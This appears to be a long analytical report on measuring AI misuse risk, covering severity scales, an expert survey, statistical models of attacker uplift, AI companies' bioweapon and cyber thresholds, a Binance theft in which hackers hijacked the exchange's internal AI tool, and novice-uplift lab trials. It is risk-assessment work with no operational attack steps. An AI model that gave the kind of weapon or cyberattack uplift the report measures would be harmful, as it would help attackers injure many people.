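| SB 53 | Over the line | Over the line | Over the line | Over the line |
| Saeri and colleagues | Level 3 of 5 | Level 4 of 5 | Level 4 of 5 | No class |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Level 2 of 6 | Level 3 of 6 | Level 4 of 6 | Level 4 of 6 |
| OpenAI | Under the line | Over the line | Over the line | Under the line |

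### Deaths against money

All of these definitions join deaths and money with an "or", so an outcome reaches a level if it is bad enough on either count. This puts an implicit price on a death. Dividing the money by the number of people at each line gives very different prices:

| Line | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
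| Saeri and colleagues, severe | 100 casualties | $100 million | $1 million |
| MIL-STD-882E, catastrophic | 1 death | $10 million | $10 million |
| SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

The highest price per death is about a thousand times the lowest, although nobody proposed these figures as the value of a life, and the thresholds that include injuries are not strictly comparable with the rest. Where the price is low, purely financial attacks easily reach the top class, whereas only enormous ones meet OpenAI's threshold.

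An analyst can avoid putting a price on deaths by keeping separate scales for deaths and money and reporting both. Anyone who needs a single ranking has to choose a price, and should state it and use it at every level. Other kinds of harm are even harder to compare. Saeri and colleagues put "authoritarian lock-in" in the same class as a million deaths, but concede it might be closer to 100 million.

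### The MIT expert survey

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

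For each of 24 risks in which they had expertise, the experts spread 100 points over the five severity levels. The points represented how likely the risk was to cause each level of harm between 2025 and 2030, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. If several kinds of harm were possible, the experts had to use the highest level. They answered once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds AI-specific safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts.

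Three of the 24 risks are deliberate misuse: cyberattacks and weapons; fraud; and disinformation and surveillance. The average probability of catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and weapons was 21.0% under business as usual (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and 12% with mitigations. The probabilities for the other two lie between 5% and 10% with mitigations, since all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only five, including cyberattacks and weapons, stayed above 10%.

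Another category, "dangerous capabilities", had 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. It includes some misuse, along with accidents and AI systems that act against human goals. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to either category, so adding the two categories' percentages would count some attacks twice.

These results also show the weakness of averaging ordinal labels. The category of weapons and cyberattacks had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, as "competitive dynamics", a race between developers that leads them to release unsafe systems. Yet the probability of catastrophe was 21.0% for one and 16.6% for the other.

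The percentages are also averages of belief, as Saeri and colleagues emphasise, and the experts have no record of accurate forecasts. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of the true risk. Its width does suggest that the experts disagreed widely, because with 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks it implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, which is larger than the 21% average. Many experts must have answered well below 21%, and some far above it.

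Some of that disagreement may be about what counts as catastrophic. One expert wrote that cyberattacks already do more damage each year than the catastrophic rating requires, and another made the same point about AI-assisted scams. Anyone who believes this should put nearly all 100 points on "catastrophic", even if they expect no deaths. If a fifth of the panel did so and the rest put 1 point there, the average would be 20.8%, close to the published figure. We can't tell from the published average alone whether the panel was split this way or every expert saw a one-in-five chance of a pandemic.

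Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) made the 21% figure sound deadlier by opening with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm "that could kill millions", and mentioning the $100 billion alternative only further down. The forecasting study described earlier gave a 0.3% yearly risk of a large epidemic, or about 1.5% over five years. That study covered a narrower danger and used a different panel, but the gap is a reason not to read 21% as a probability of mass death.

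Researchers can also move the line after the survey by combining levels of harm. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which compares the risks that large companies acknowledge with the experts' judgements, combines "severe" and "catastrophic" into one figure. This lowers the line from a million deaths to about 100 casualties, and from $100 billion to $100 million. The paper also describes the figures as medians, which can be far below the average when a few experts give very high answers.

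The survey has no baseline for harm that would occur without AI, so it can't measure uplift. A reader of *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a post announcing the study, asked how much the answers would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they hardly changed, the experts might be attributing to AI some harm that would have happened anyway. The survey does show which risks the experts consider worst, and that they expect mitigations to help. The size of that benefit is uncertain because each expert had to imagine the mitigations.

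### Many small harms

Suppose criminals use an AI system to steal $5,000 from each of 20 million people over five years. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, each theft is negligible, but the $100 billion total is catastrophic. The severity rating therefore depends on the rule for which harms to count together.

The survey question left unclear whether to count total losses over time or the losses from a single attack. Some experts added up the losses, dividing the $100 billion by five years to get a threshold of $20 billion a year. Another calculated that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year, out of work for one year, would amount to catastrophic harm, even in a future that went well overall. These experts were in effect answering a different question from anyone who pictured a single devastating attack.

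Other scales exclude accumulated harm. SB 53 requires a single incident, and MIT warns that the tracker does not capture harms that build up across many events. Wisakanto and colleagues call this buildup "accrual" and let assessors write a scenario for the accumulated total. Unless an assessor does so, a hundred small scenarios rank no higher than one, because the report card shows only the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group.

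Insurers separate single large losses from accumulated small ones by using two exceedance curves, which show how likely losses are to exceed a given amount. One curve covers the largest single loss in a year, and the other covers the year's total. If 1,000 attacks a year cost $2 million each, the total is $2 billion, even though no single loss comes close to $1 billion. A misuse model could report both curves. The total alone would be misleading, since a country can absorb thousands of scattered losses more easily than one loss of the same total size to its banks or power grid.

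### Just under a line

With a single line, an event that falls short of it counts as a "no", as the epidemic with 90,000 deaths did. Adding levels makes each step smaller but creates more places where a small difference changes the class. On the six-level scale, 39,000 and 41,000 deaths fall into different classes, while 41,000 and 3.4 million share one. Recording the number of deaths next to the label solves this for past attacks.

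These lines are harder to apply to forecasts, because a small change near a line can look like a large one. Suppose harm counts as "catastrophic" above a million deaths, and an attack would kill between 800,000 and 1.2 million people, with every number in between equally likely. The probability of catastrophic harm is 50%. A safeguard that cuts deaths by a fifth lowers the range to between 640,000 and 960,000, so that probability falls to zero even though four fifths of the expected deaths remain.

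The experts spread their points over several levels, which makes this visible because the lost 50 points reappear under "severe". Reporting only the catastrophic share hides it again. Saeri and colleagues use a 10% mark to compare risks, which adds a second line, and they acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across that mark.

### Attacks that fail by luck

Suppose malicious software is an hour away from shutting down every hospital in a region when an engineer happens to notice it, and nobody is hurt. On a scale that measures actual harm, as the incident tracker's does, this attack is negligible. MIL-STD-882E classifies a hazard by the harm that could result, so the same attack would be catastrophic.

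SB 53 uses both approaches. "Catastrophic risk" covers harm that could happen, but for misuse, the law's main category of reportable incident requires harm to have occurred. A company could therefore have to plan for such an attack but have no duty under that category to report one that narrowly failed.

An incident record can include both actual and potential severity, since both are useful. Potential severity needs a limit, because one can imagine almost any phishing email leading to disaster. A reasonable rule is to start from the point the attack reached and ask what would probably have happened next. Suppose an engineer notices malicious software before it shuts down a region's hospitals, but would notice it in time in only one case out of ten. The record could then read "no harm, with a 90% chance of a regional hospital shutdown". It should also include why the attack failed, since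 automatic monitoring would probably stop the next attack of the same kind, but an engineer who happened to be working late probably wouldn't.

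## Partial and decisive uplift to an attacker

How much an AI system contributed to an attack depends on how the same attacker would have fared against the same target without the system, which nobody can observe. A record of what the attack did, or nearly did, is therefore not enough to determine the system's contribution.

Suppose an attacker would succeed with probability p₀ without the AI system and p₁ with it. The uplift in the chance of success is p₁ − p₀. The ratio p₁/p₀ describes the same change but can give the opposite impression of its size. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is tenfold, but it adds only 0.09 percentage points.

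Uplift is decisive when the attacker's chance of success is low without help (p₀) and high with it (p₁), for example 2% and 60%. A rise from 2% to 8% is only partial uplift, because the attacker will still probably fail. A rise from 50% to 95% is large but neither partial nor decisive, because the attacker already had an even chance without help.

### Who gets help, and what it changes

The value of help depends on who receives it, as in the earlier example of the novice and the expert team, and on whether it eases one step of an attack or most of them.

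Help can also act on different parts of the formula for expected harm. The research organisation SaferAI, which led the work on *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, separates three kinds of uplift:

- volume uplift: attackers launch more attacks
- efficacy uplift: an attack is more likely to succeed
- target uplift: attackers can go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims

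Volume and efficacy uplift change how often harm occurs, while target uplift mainly changes how severe it is. Suppose a gang makes 100 attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. Doubling the attempts, the success rate or the size of the target doubles the expected harm from $1 million to $2 million a year. But doubling the attempts or the success rate leads to about two $1 million attacks a year, while doubling the target size leads to about one $2 million attack. If a severity level starts at $1.5 million per attack, only target uplift brings the gang's attacks up to that level.

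In practice the three affect one another. Larger targets usually have better defences, so a gang that moves from small firms to banks might see its success rate halve while the damage per success grows tenfold. Expected harm would be five times as high, but an analyst who counted only successful attacks would conclude that it had fallen. Efficacy uplift can also raise severity, because a thief who works faster can take more before the victim reacts.

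### A chain of five steps

Consider an attack with five steps, all of which must succeed. The attacker has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at each of the first four and a 0.1 chance at the fifth. We assume for now that the steps are independent.

| Steps the AI system helps with | Calculation | Chance of success | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5⁴ × 0.1 | 0.00625 | 1 |
| The four easy steps, raised to 0.9 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 | 0.0656 | 10.5 |
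| The hard step only, raised to 0.5 | 0.5⁴ × 0.5 | 0.0313 | 5 |
| All five, as above | 0.9⁴ × 0.5 | 0.328 | 52.5 |
| The four easy steps, if the hard step is impossible | 0.9⁴ × 0 | 0 | – |

Each improvement adds 40 percentage points to the chance of success at one step. This multiplies the attacker's overall chance of success by 1.8 at an easy step and by 5 at the hard step. Improving the hard step has the largest effect of any single improvement, but improving all four easy steps multiplies the overall chance by 10.5. Help with the easy steps can therefore matter even if the hard step stays the same, although even perfect help with those four steps can't raise the overall chance above 0.1.

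Partial uplift is harmless if the remaining step is literally impossible for the attacker. It is also nearly harmless if it helps with a step the attacker could already do, since raising that step's probability from 0.97 to 0.99 multiplies the chance of overall success by only 1.02. But if the hard step has a one-in-a-million chance, help with the other four still makes success 10.5 times as likely, though it remains extremely rare. An impossible step can also become possible later. If a new supplier or a better AI model raises its probability from 0 to 0.1, attackers who already have help with the other steps have a 6.6% chance of success instead of 0.6%.

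Small uplifts add up across attackers. If a country faces ten independent attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 6% without the AI system and 49% with its help on the four easy steps, even though each attacker still fails more than nine times in ten.

Partial uplifts also combine across steps, and their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Help with the easy steps alone adds 5.9 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, and help with the hard step alone adds 2.5, but help with both adds 32.2. If one company's model eases the first four steps and another's eases the fifth, each company could test its own product, find a modest uplift, and miss most of the risk from an attacker who uses both. SaferAI and its co-authors make the related objection that capability thresholds ignore how capabilities interact. If AI systems raise the probability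 of success at each of the five steps to 0.9, the attacker succeeds 59% of the time, and the partial uplifts are together decisive.

Whether help looks decisive also depends on when someone asks. An attacker with help on the four easy steps will probably fail. But if such an attack does succeed, the chance that it would have failed without the help is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.0656 − 0.00625) / 0.0656 ≈ 0.90

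provided that the help never turns a success into a failure. An investigator who studies only successful attacks would find that the AI system was usually necessary. A tester who studies all attempts would find that it was rarely enough.

### Dropping the independence assumption

The multiple of 10.5 depends heavily on success at each step being independent of success at the others. In each row of the next table, attackers have the same average chances of success as before: 0.5 at each easy step without help, 0.9 with help, and 0.1 at the hard step.

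| How the steps are related | Success without AI | Success with help on the easy steps | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 0.00625 | 0.0656 | 10.5 |
| The four easy steps succeed or fail together | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| One attacker in ten always manages the hard step and the rest never do | 0.00625 | 0.0656 | 10.5 |
| The same, and that one in ten never fails an easy step either | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

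When the easy steps succeed or fail together, they behave like a single step, so the attacker gains a factor of 1.8 once instead of four times. In the last row the help achieves nothing, because the experts didn't need it and the novices who did can't get past the hard step. An analyst who multiplied the averages would report a tenfold increase in a risk that hadn't changed, and put the baseline at a sixteenth of its true value.

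The third row has the same averages as full independence, but the danger is different. Help with the other steps is decisive for the one attacker in ten who can manage the hard step, raising the chance of success from 6% to 66%. It is useless to everyone else, though the average of 6.6% makes it look like a small benefit for all. A specialist who has mastered one difficult laboratory technique but knows little about the rest of an attack would fit this pattern. Skilled hacking groups tend to be good at most things, so they are probably closer to the last row.

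The simple chain also leaves out retries. If each try at the hard step has a 0.1 chance of success, seven independent tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52, about the same as a single try with direct help that raises its chance to 0.5. An AI system that only saves time on the easy steps could therefore be as useful as one that explains the hard step, if the attacker spends the saved time on more tries. This works only when tries fail by chance, since an attacker who lacks the necessary skill will fail all seven for the same reason. In a cyberattack, an early failure may also alert the target.

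### How AI companies grade uplift

Three leading developers divide dangerous help into levels. This table gives their levels for biological and chemical weapons. Google's levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
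| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons: ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain weapons and deploy them | Novel weapons: ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Google | Tracked: uplift with a material risk of "significant but not severe harm" | Critical: uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capabilities as ones that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as ones that create a qualitatively new route. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) similarly distinguishes between known and novel weapons. In both documents, the attacker's starting skill and the weapon both change between levels.

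Some combinations do not clearly fit either category. For example, an expert team that uses AI to make a known pathogen is neither a novice with a known threat nor an expert with a novel one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, adds a third tier below the equivalents of High and Critical for models that provide "minor uplift" or lower barriers to experts. But a little help may be decisive for experts in particular, because they can already do the steps that stop non-experts.

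The bottom tier also combines no uplift with partial uplift, since it includes models with minimal advantage over a search engine. The bottom tier's examples include troubleshooting common failures without being asked and giving step-by-step instructions with specific parameters. The middle tier's examples include help that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting", so an assessor could argue for either tier when a model is good at troubleshooting.

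By contrast, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates its two levels by the severity of the harm. Both concern uplift to attackers with low to medium resources. Google added the Tracked level in version 3.1, on April 17, to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google updated for the new version. The Tracked level addresses a large amount of help towards a small attack, but not a small amount of help towards a huge one. Google has no Tracked level for cyberattacks, where moderate harm is much more common.

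The companies also measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021 for its High level in biology, Google against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic against the best AI models of 2023 for its novel-weapons threshold. Two companies could therefore test the same model on the same people and report different uplifts without either making a mistake.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI's levels describe what the model can do. A High model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against "reasonably hardened" targets. This is largely volume uplift. A Critical model can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it can devise and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal. Testers can check these abilities more directly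 than they can check "meaningful assistance", but the tests don't measure uplift, which also depends on the attacker. An intelligence service with its own supply of unknown flaws gains less from the model than a small gang does.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. By September 1, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical definition, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's practice has been to treat a model as over a threshold when it can't rule this out. That caution is sensible, but it means that a rating alone doesn't show whether the evidence was strong or inconclusive.

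These definitions are also still changing. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 to follow the threat of concern more closely (Anthropic, 2026, version history). In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework too (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

### What "significantly" leaves open

The five-step chain offers a way to test the qualifying words. Here are four reasonable readings of "significantly help", applied to an attacker who starts with a 0.6% chance of success:

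| Reading of "significantly help" | Easy steps helped (6.6%) | Hard step helped (3.1%) | All steps helped (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at least doubles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success rises by at least 10 percentage points | No | No | Yes |
| Success becomes more likely than not | No | No | No |
| The help eases the main barrier | No | Yes | Yes |

The readings give conflicting results in every column. Under the last reading, help that does less for the attacker qualifies while help that does more does not. An assessor could therefore place the same model above or below the threshold without misreading the policy.

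OpenAI's phrase sets a somewhat stricter standard than "meaningful" alone would, because the assistance has to enable novices to create the threat. If 93% of novices still fail with the model's help, it arguably hasn't enabled them. But some would succeed, and the definition doesn't specify what share must succeed for the model to count as having enabled novices.

Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is ambiguous in a different way, because "severe" could describe either the harm an attack would cause or the increase in expected harm. If a model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, the attack itself would be severe, but the increase in expected harm is 100 deaths.

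Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold comes closest to defining a level of uplift. The attacker is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, that wants to design and deploy a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The threshold compares access to the model with recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide. An assessor can at least ask whether a given team would do as well with the model as with the specialist.

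Even this definition doesn't include a success rate. If the specialist would give the team a 40% chance of success and the model gives it 20%, it is unclear whether the model "functionally" substitutes for the specialist. The team's chance with the specialist also matters, since a model could replace the specialist perfectly and the project could still be likely to fail at manufacturing.

Qualifying words such as "significantly" don't define a level of uplift, although the rest of the definition often identifies the attacker and the task fairly well. The definition lacks a number, such as "raises the chance that a person with a biology degree completes the attack from below 1% to above 10%". The companies have a decent reason to leave this out, because trials can measure individual steps much more easily than a complete attack, and a precise figure would suggest more knowledge than anyone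 has. A stated range would still help outsiders see whether a company and its critics disagreed about the model or about the meaning of "significantly".

### The Binance theft

On or around October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it had already linked to a $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The harm is easy to place on a severity scale, but how much AI helped the attackers is harder to grade.

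*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the account Binance published on November 3. In June, an employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its digital wallets. In September, they drew another engineer into a fake job interview, with one of them posing as a project director, and sent a coding exercise that contained malicious software. On October 20, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. They later drained the funds through an engineer's machine.

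AI played up to three roles in this case. In June, the hackers used an AI product as bait for the employee, but any popular program would have worked, and no AI system helped them carry out the trick. In October, an AI system did help them, but it belonged to the victim. The third possible role, the hackers' own use of AI, is disputed.

Security experts interviewed by Bloomberg suspect that the group used AI to research targets and deceive employees, but Constantin stresses that nobody has confirmed this. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents directly carried out the attack, but thinks its speed suggests that the hackers used AI to improve their methods. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that the hackers took the money in as little as 20 minutes. Its head of research told Sabin (2026), in *How North Korea perfected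 the crypto heist*, that a computer must have approved the transactions because they came too fast for a person. This speed is good evidence of automation, but ordinary scripts can also send transactions quickly.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, arguing that apart from the hijacked internal tool, the hackers used classic methods: poisoned software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he says. This is a strong argument against decisive uplift but a weaker one against partial uplift, because a hacker who can write a convincing message without AI may still write more or better ones with it.

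The counterfactual formula gives very different results depending on information missing from the public accounts, which are compatible with all three of the following cases. Suppose the hackers had a 30% chance of success with the internal AI tool. If they would have had a 20% chance without it, the probability that the tool was necessary is one third, and an analyst might attribute $2.1 billion of the loss to it. If their chance without it was only 3%, the probability is 90% and the share is about $5.7 billion. If they could easily have reached the other computers by another route, the share is close to zero.

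The group's record suggests a high baseline, because it had stolen $1.5 billion from Bybit the year before. Ari Redbord of the analysis firm TRM Labs estimated that North Korea took about as much from Binance in one evening as it had in the previous six years combined. A jump of that size shows that something changed, but the cause could be target uplift from AI or the amount of money that Binance held.

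Roberts reports that other companies froze about $2.5 billion of the stolen funds, which left a net loss of roughly $3.8 billion. The gross and net losses both fall in the second-highest class of the MIT survey's five-level scale, so the severity rating is the same for either figure. The uplift rating is less certain. On present evidence, partial uplift seems the most defensible description, since the hackers were experts with a long record and Binance has confirmed that an AI tool played a part in one step.

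The companies' thresholds also fit the internal tool poorly, because they mostly concern what a model lets its users do, and the legitimate user here was Binance. A developer that screened customers or banned suspicious accounts would have had little reason to exclude the exchange. Tighter limits on what the tool could access inside Binance might have helped more, whether or not the underlying model counted as dangerous.

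## How experiments measure partial uplift

Researchers can't rerun the Binance theft without the AI tool to see whether it would still have succeeded, so they run experiments with volunteers instead. They give an AI system to a random half of the group, withhold it from the rest, and compare how the two halves do on harmless tasks that resemble parts of an attack. In the largest such trial in a biology laboratory, people with AI were no more likely to finish, but they tended to get further.

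### The Active Site trial

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, it was still unclear whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. A METR researcher and the research group Active Site tested this in summer 2025.

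*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial in which Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any large language model (LLM) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs and then worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

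The five tasks simulated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The first was a pipetting exercise, followed by three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) and a measurement task, RNA quantification. Assessors scored each sample without knowing which group it came from. Besides completion, they recorded a "milestone" for each task, intended as an intermediate result.

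| | Milestone, internet | Milestone, AI | Completed, internet | Completed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | – | – | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main outcome. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks, so the trial showed no benefit from AI. None of the other differences in the table is statistically significant either. Cell culture comes closest, with a P value of 0.059, which means that a lead at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group also completed that task about six days sooner on average.

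Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says its main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right only if "large" means more than about two and a half times. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

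### Why few finishers mean little information

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a trial with about 75 people per group would have had a 90% chance of detecting that gap. Experts and forecasters in a companion survey predicted rates of 12% and 27%. The actual rates were far lower, which left the trial with much less power than planned.

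Partial uplift is harder to detect when few people finish the task without AI. In the internet group, 5 people finished and 71 didn't, so the odds of finishing were 5 to 71. If AI doubled those odds, the completion rate would rise from 6.6% to 12.3%, or about 4.5 extra finishers in a group of this size. Chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 3.6 people. If half the people finished without AI, doubling the odds would raise the rate to two thirds. That would be about 13 extra finishers, while chance would typically move the difference by about 6. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only 36% power to detect doubled odds and 73% to detect tripled odds.

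A yes-or-no endpoint also treats someone who never started the same as someone who failed at the last step. If AI changes the odds by the same modest factor at every level, the information in a trial is roughly proportional to

1 − (p₀³ + p₁³ + … + p_M³)

where pⱼ is the share of participants who end at level *j*. With 10% finishing and 90% not, this comes to 1 − 0.001 − 0.729 = 0.27. With participants spread evenly over six levels, it is 0.97. The yes-or-no trial would need about 3.6 times as many people to detect the same effect.

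### Counting steps

Hong and colleagues therefore split the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it, and recorded how far each person got. At 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. The exception was completing molecular cloning.

Leading at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than leading in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at the earlier ones. Suppose 50 people in the AI group start a task and 40 in the group without AI, and both groups then lose the same proportion at each step. The AI group would lead at every step, even though AI had only affected how many people started.

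Ordinal regression takes this nesting into account by using one result per person and task, the furthest step reached. The version in the trial has the form

log [P(Y ≥ k) / P(Y < k)] = αₖ + βx

Here *Y* is the furthest step a person reaches, and *x* is 1 for someone with AI and 0 for someone without. The number αₖ reflects how hard it is to reach step *k*, and β is the effect of AI. AI multiplies the odds of reaching step *k* or further by e^β, the odds ratio. "Reached step *k* or further" is a nested yes-or-no event, like "level *j* or worse" on a harm scale.

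The equation has a separate αₖ for each step but only one β, so in this model AI multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step. The published counts allow a rough check of this assumption. In cell culture, 49 of the 76 people in the internet group reached the milestone, which gives odds of 49 to 27, or 1.8. In the AI group, 58 of 77 did, which gives odds of 3.1 and an odds ratio of 1.7. The odds ratio for completion is 1.8, so a single β fits both results well. In molecular cloning, however, the odds ratio is 1.3 for the milestone and 0.8 for completion.

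So few people completed the cloning task that the reversal could easily be chance. If it is real, a single odds ratio would hide it, because the estimate depends mostly on the many people at early steps. An AI system that got more people started but didn't help anyone finish could show a clear benefit in this analysis.

In the trial, the estimated probability that the odds ratio exceeds 1 ranges from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. These are posterior probabilities, which combine the data with weak starting assumptions. They describe the direction of the effect, not its size, so even 96% is compatible with a very small benefit. At 81%, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that AI had no effect or made performance worse.

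### What the researchers planned in advance

Researchers who find no effect on their main outcome can usually find another measure that looks better, so the choice of analysis matters. Hong and colleagues preregistered the main outcome, the completion of each task and the milestones. They later added a statistical model that pools all five tasks, and they describe the evidence on step-by-step progress as exploratory. The pooled model estimates that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

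The milestones are therefore the best test of whether grading was a fair choice or a convenient one. The AI group led on three of the four milestones in the table and was about even on the fourth. None of the leads was statistically significant, but they were in the same direction as the exploratory results. Together, the milestones and the exploratory results make a modest benefit more likely than not, a much weaker conclusion than "21 of 22 steps" suggests.

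The milestone for virus production didn't work as an intermediate level. On a properly nested scale, the number of people who complete a task can't exceed the number who reach its milestone, but in the AI group 14 people completed virus production and only 10 reached the milestone. The two criteria measured different properties of the sample, and the researchers had lowered the completion threshold to a fifth of its original value after the trial, though before they knew who was in which group. The later step-by-step scale uses an easier version of the milestone.

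### Mid-2025 models and their mistakes

The participants mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to them in August, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. All of these models are now several generations old, so we can't use the results to estimate how much current models help novices.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a more specific reason to expect a different result today. In the cloning task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested a mix of right and wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials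 and a method that could have worked.

| | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the selection step | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after the selection step | 21% | 41% |
| Expected completions if all 60 had passed | 13 | 25 |

The last row estimates the number of successes if a better model had given all 60 people the right advice. The model would have added one success under the original coding and doubled the number of successes under the new coding. The second estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the same trial gives very different forecasts depending on how researchers code one step.

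Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect a new trial could find more uplift, partly because the older models also handled poorly written questions badly. But better models may not remove every obstacle. Both groups in the original trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used LLMs more were not clearly better at cell culture.

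### Tests on screen and on paper

Novices gain more from LLMs when the task involves no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science or engineering background alternated between working with and without LLMs. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and mostly did a single coding task in one of the two conditions. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

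The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so novices with LLMs still got most answers wrong. The scoring may also exaggerate the change. Several of the benchmarks include questions that require selecting every true statement in a list. Suppose a list has ten statements, one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, and the judgements are independent. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly would then get 5% of answers right, while someone who judges 84% correctly would get 17%. A 10-point improvement per statement would more than triple the share of correct answers. Both measures are valid, but an analyst who wants a probability of success has to know whether the real task is more like judging one statement or getting a whole list right.

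LLMs working alone often did better than novices who used them, so the novices were probably not getting the most out of the models. More skilled users might get more out of them, but evidence on experts comes mainly from written work. In trials reported in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's capabilities and safety tests, biologists with PhDs wrote plans that graders scored as fractions of a complete plan. Biologists with access to a model averaged 0.64, while those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

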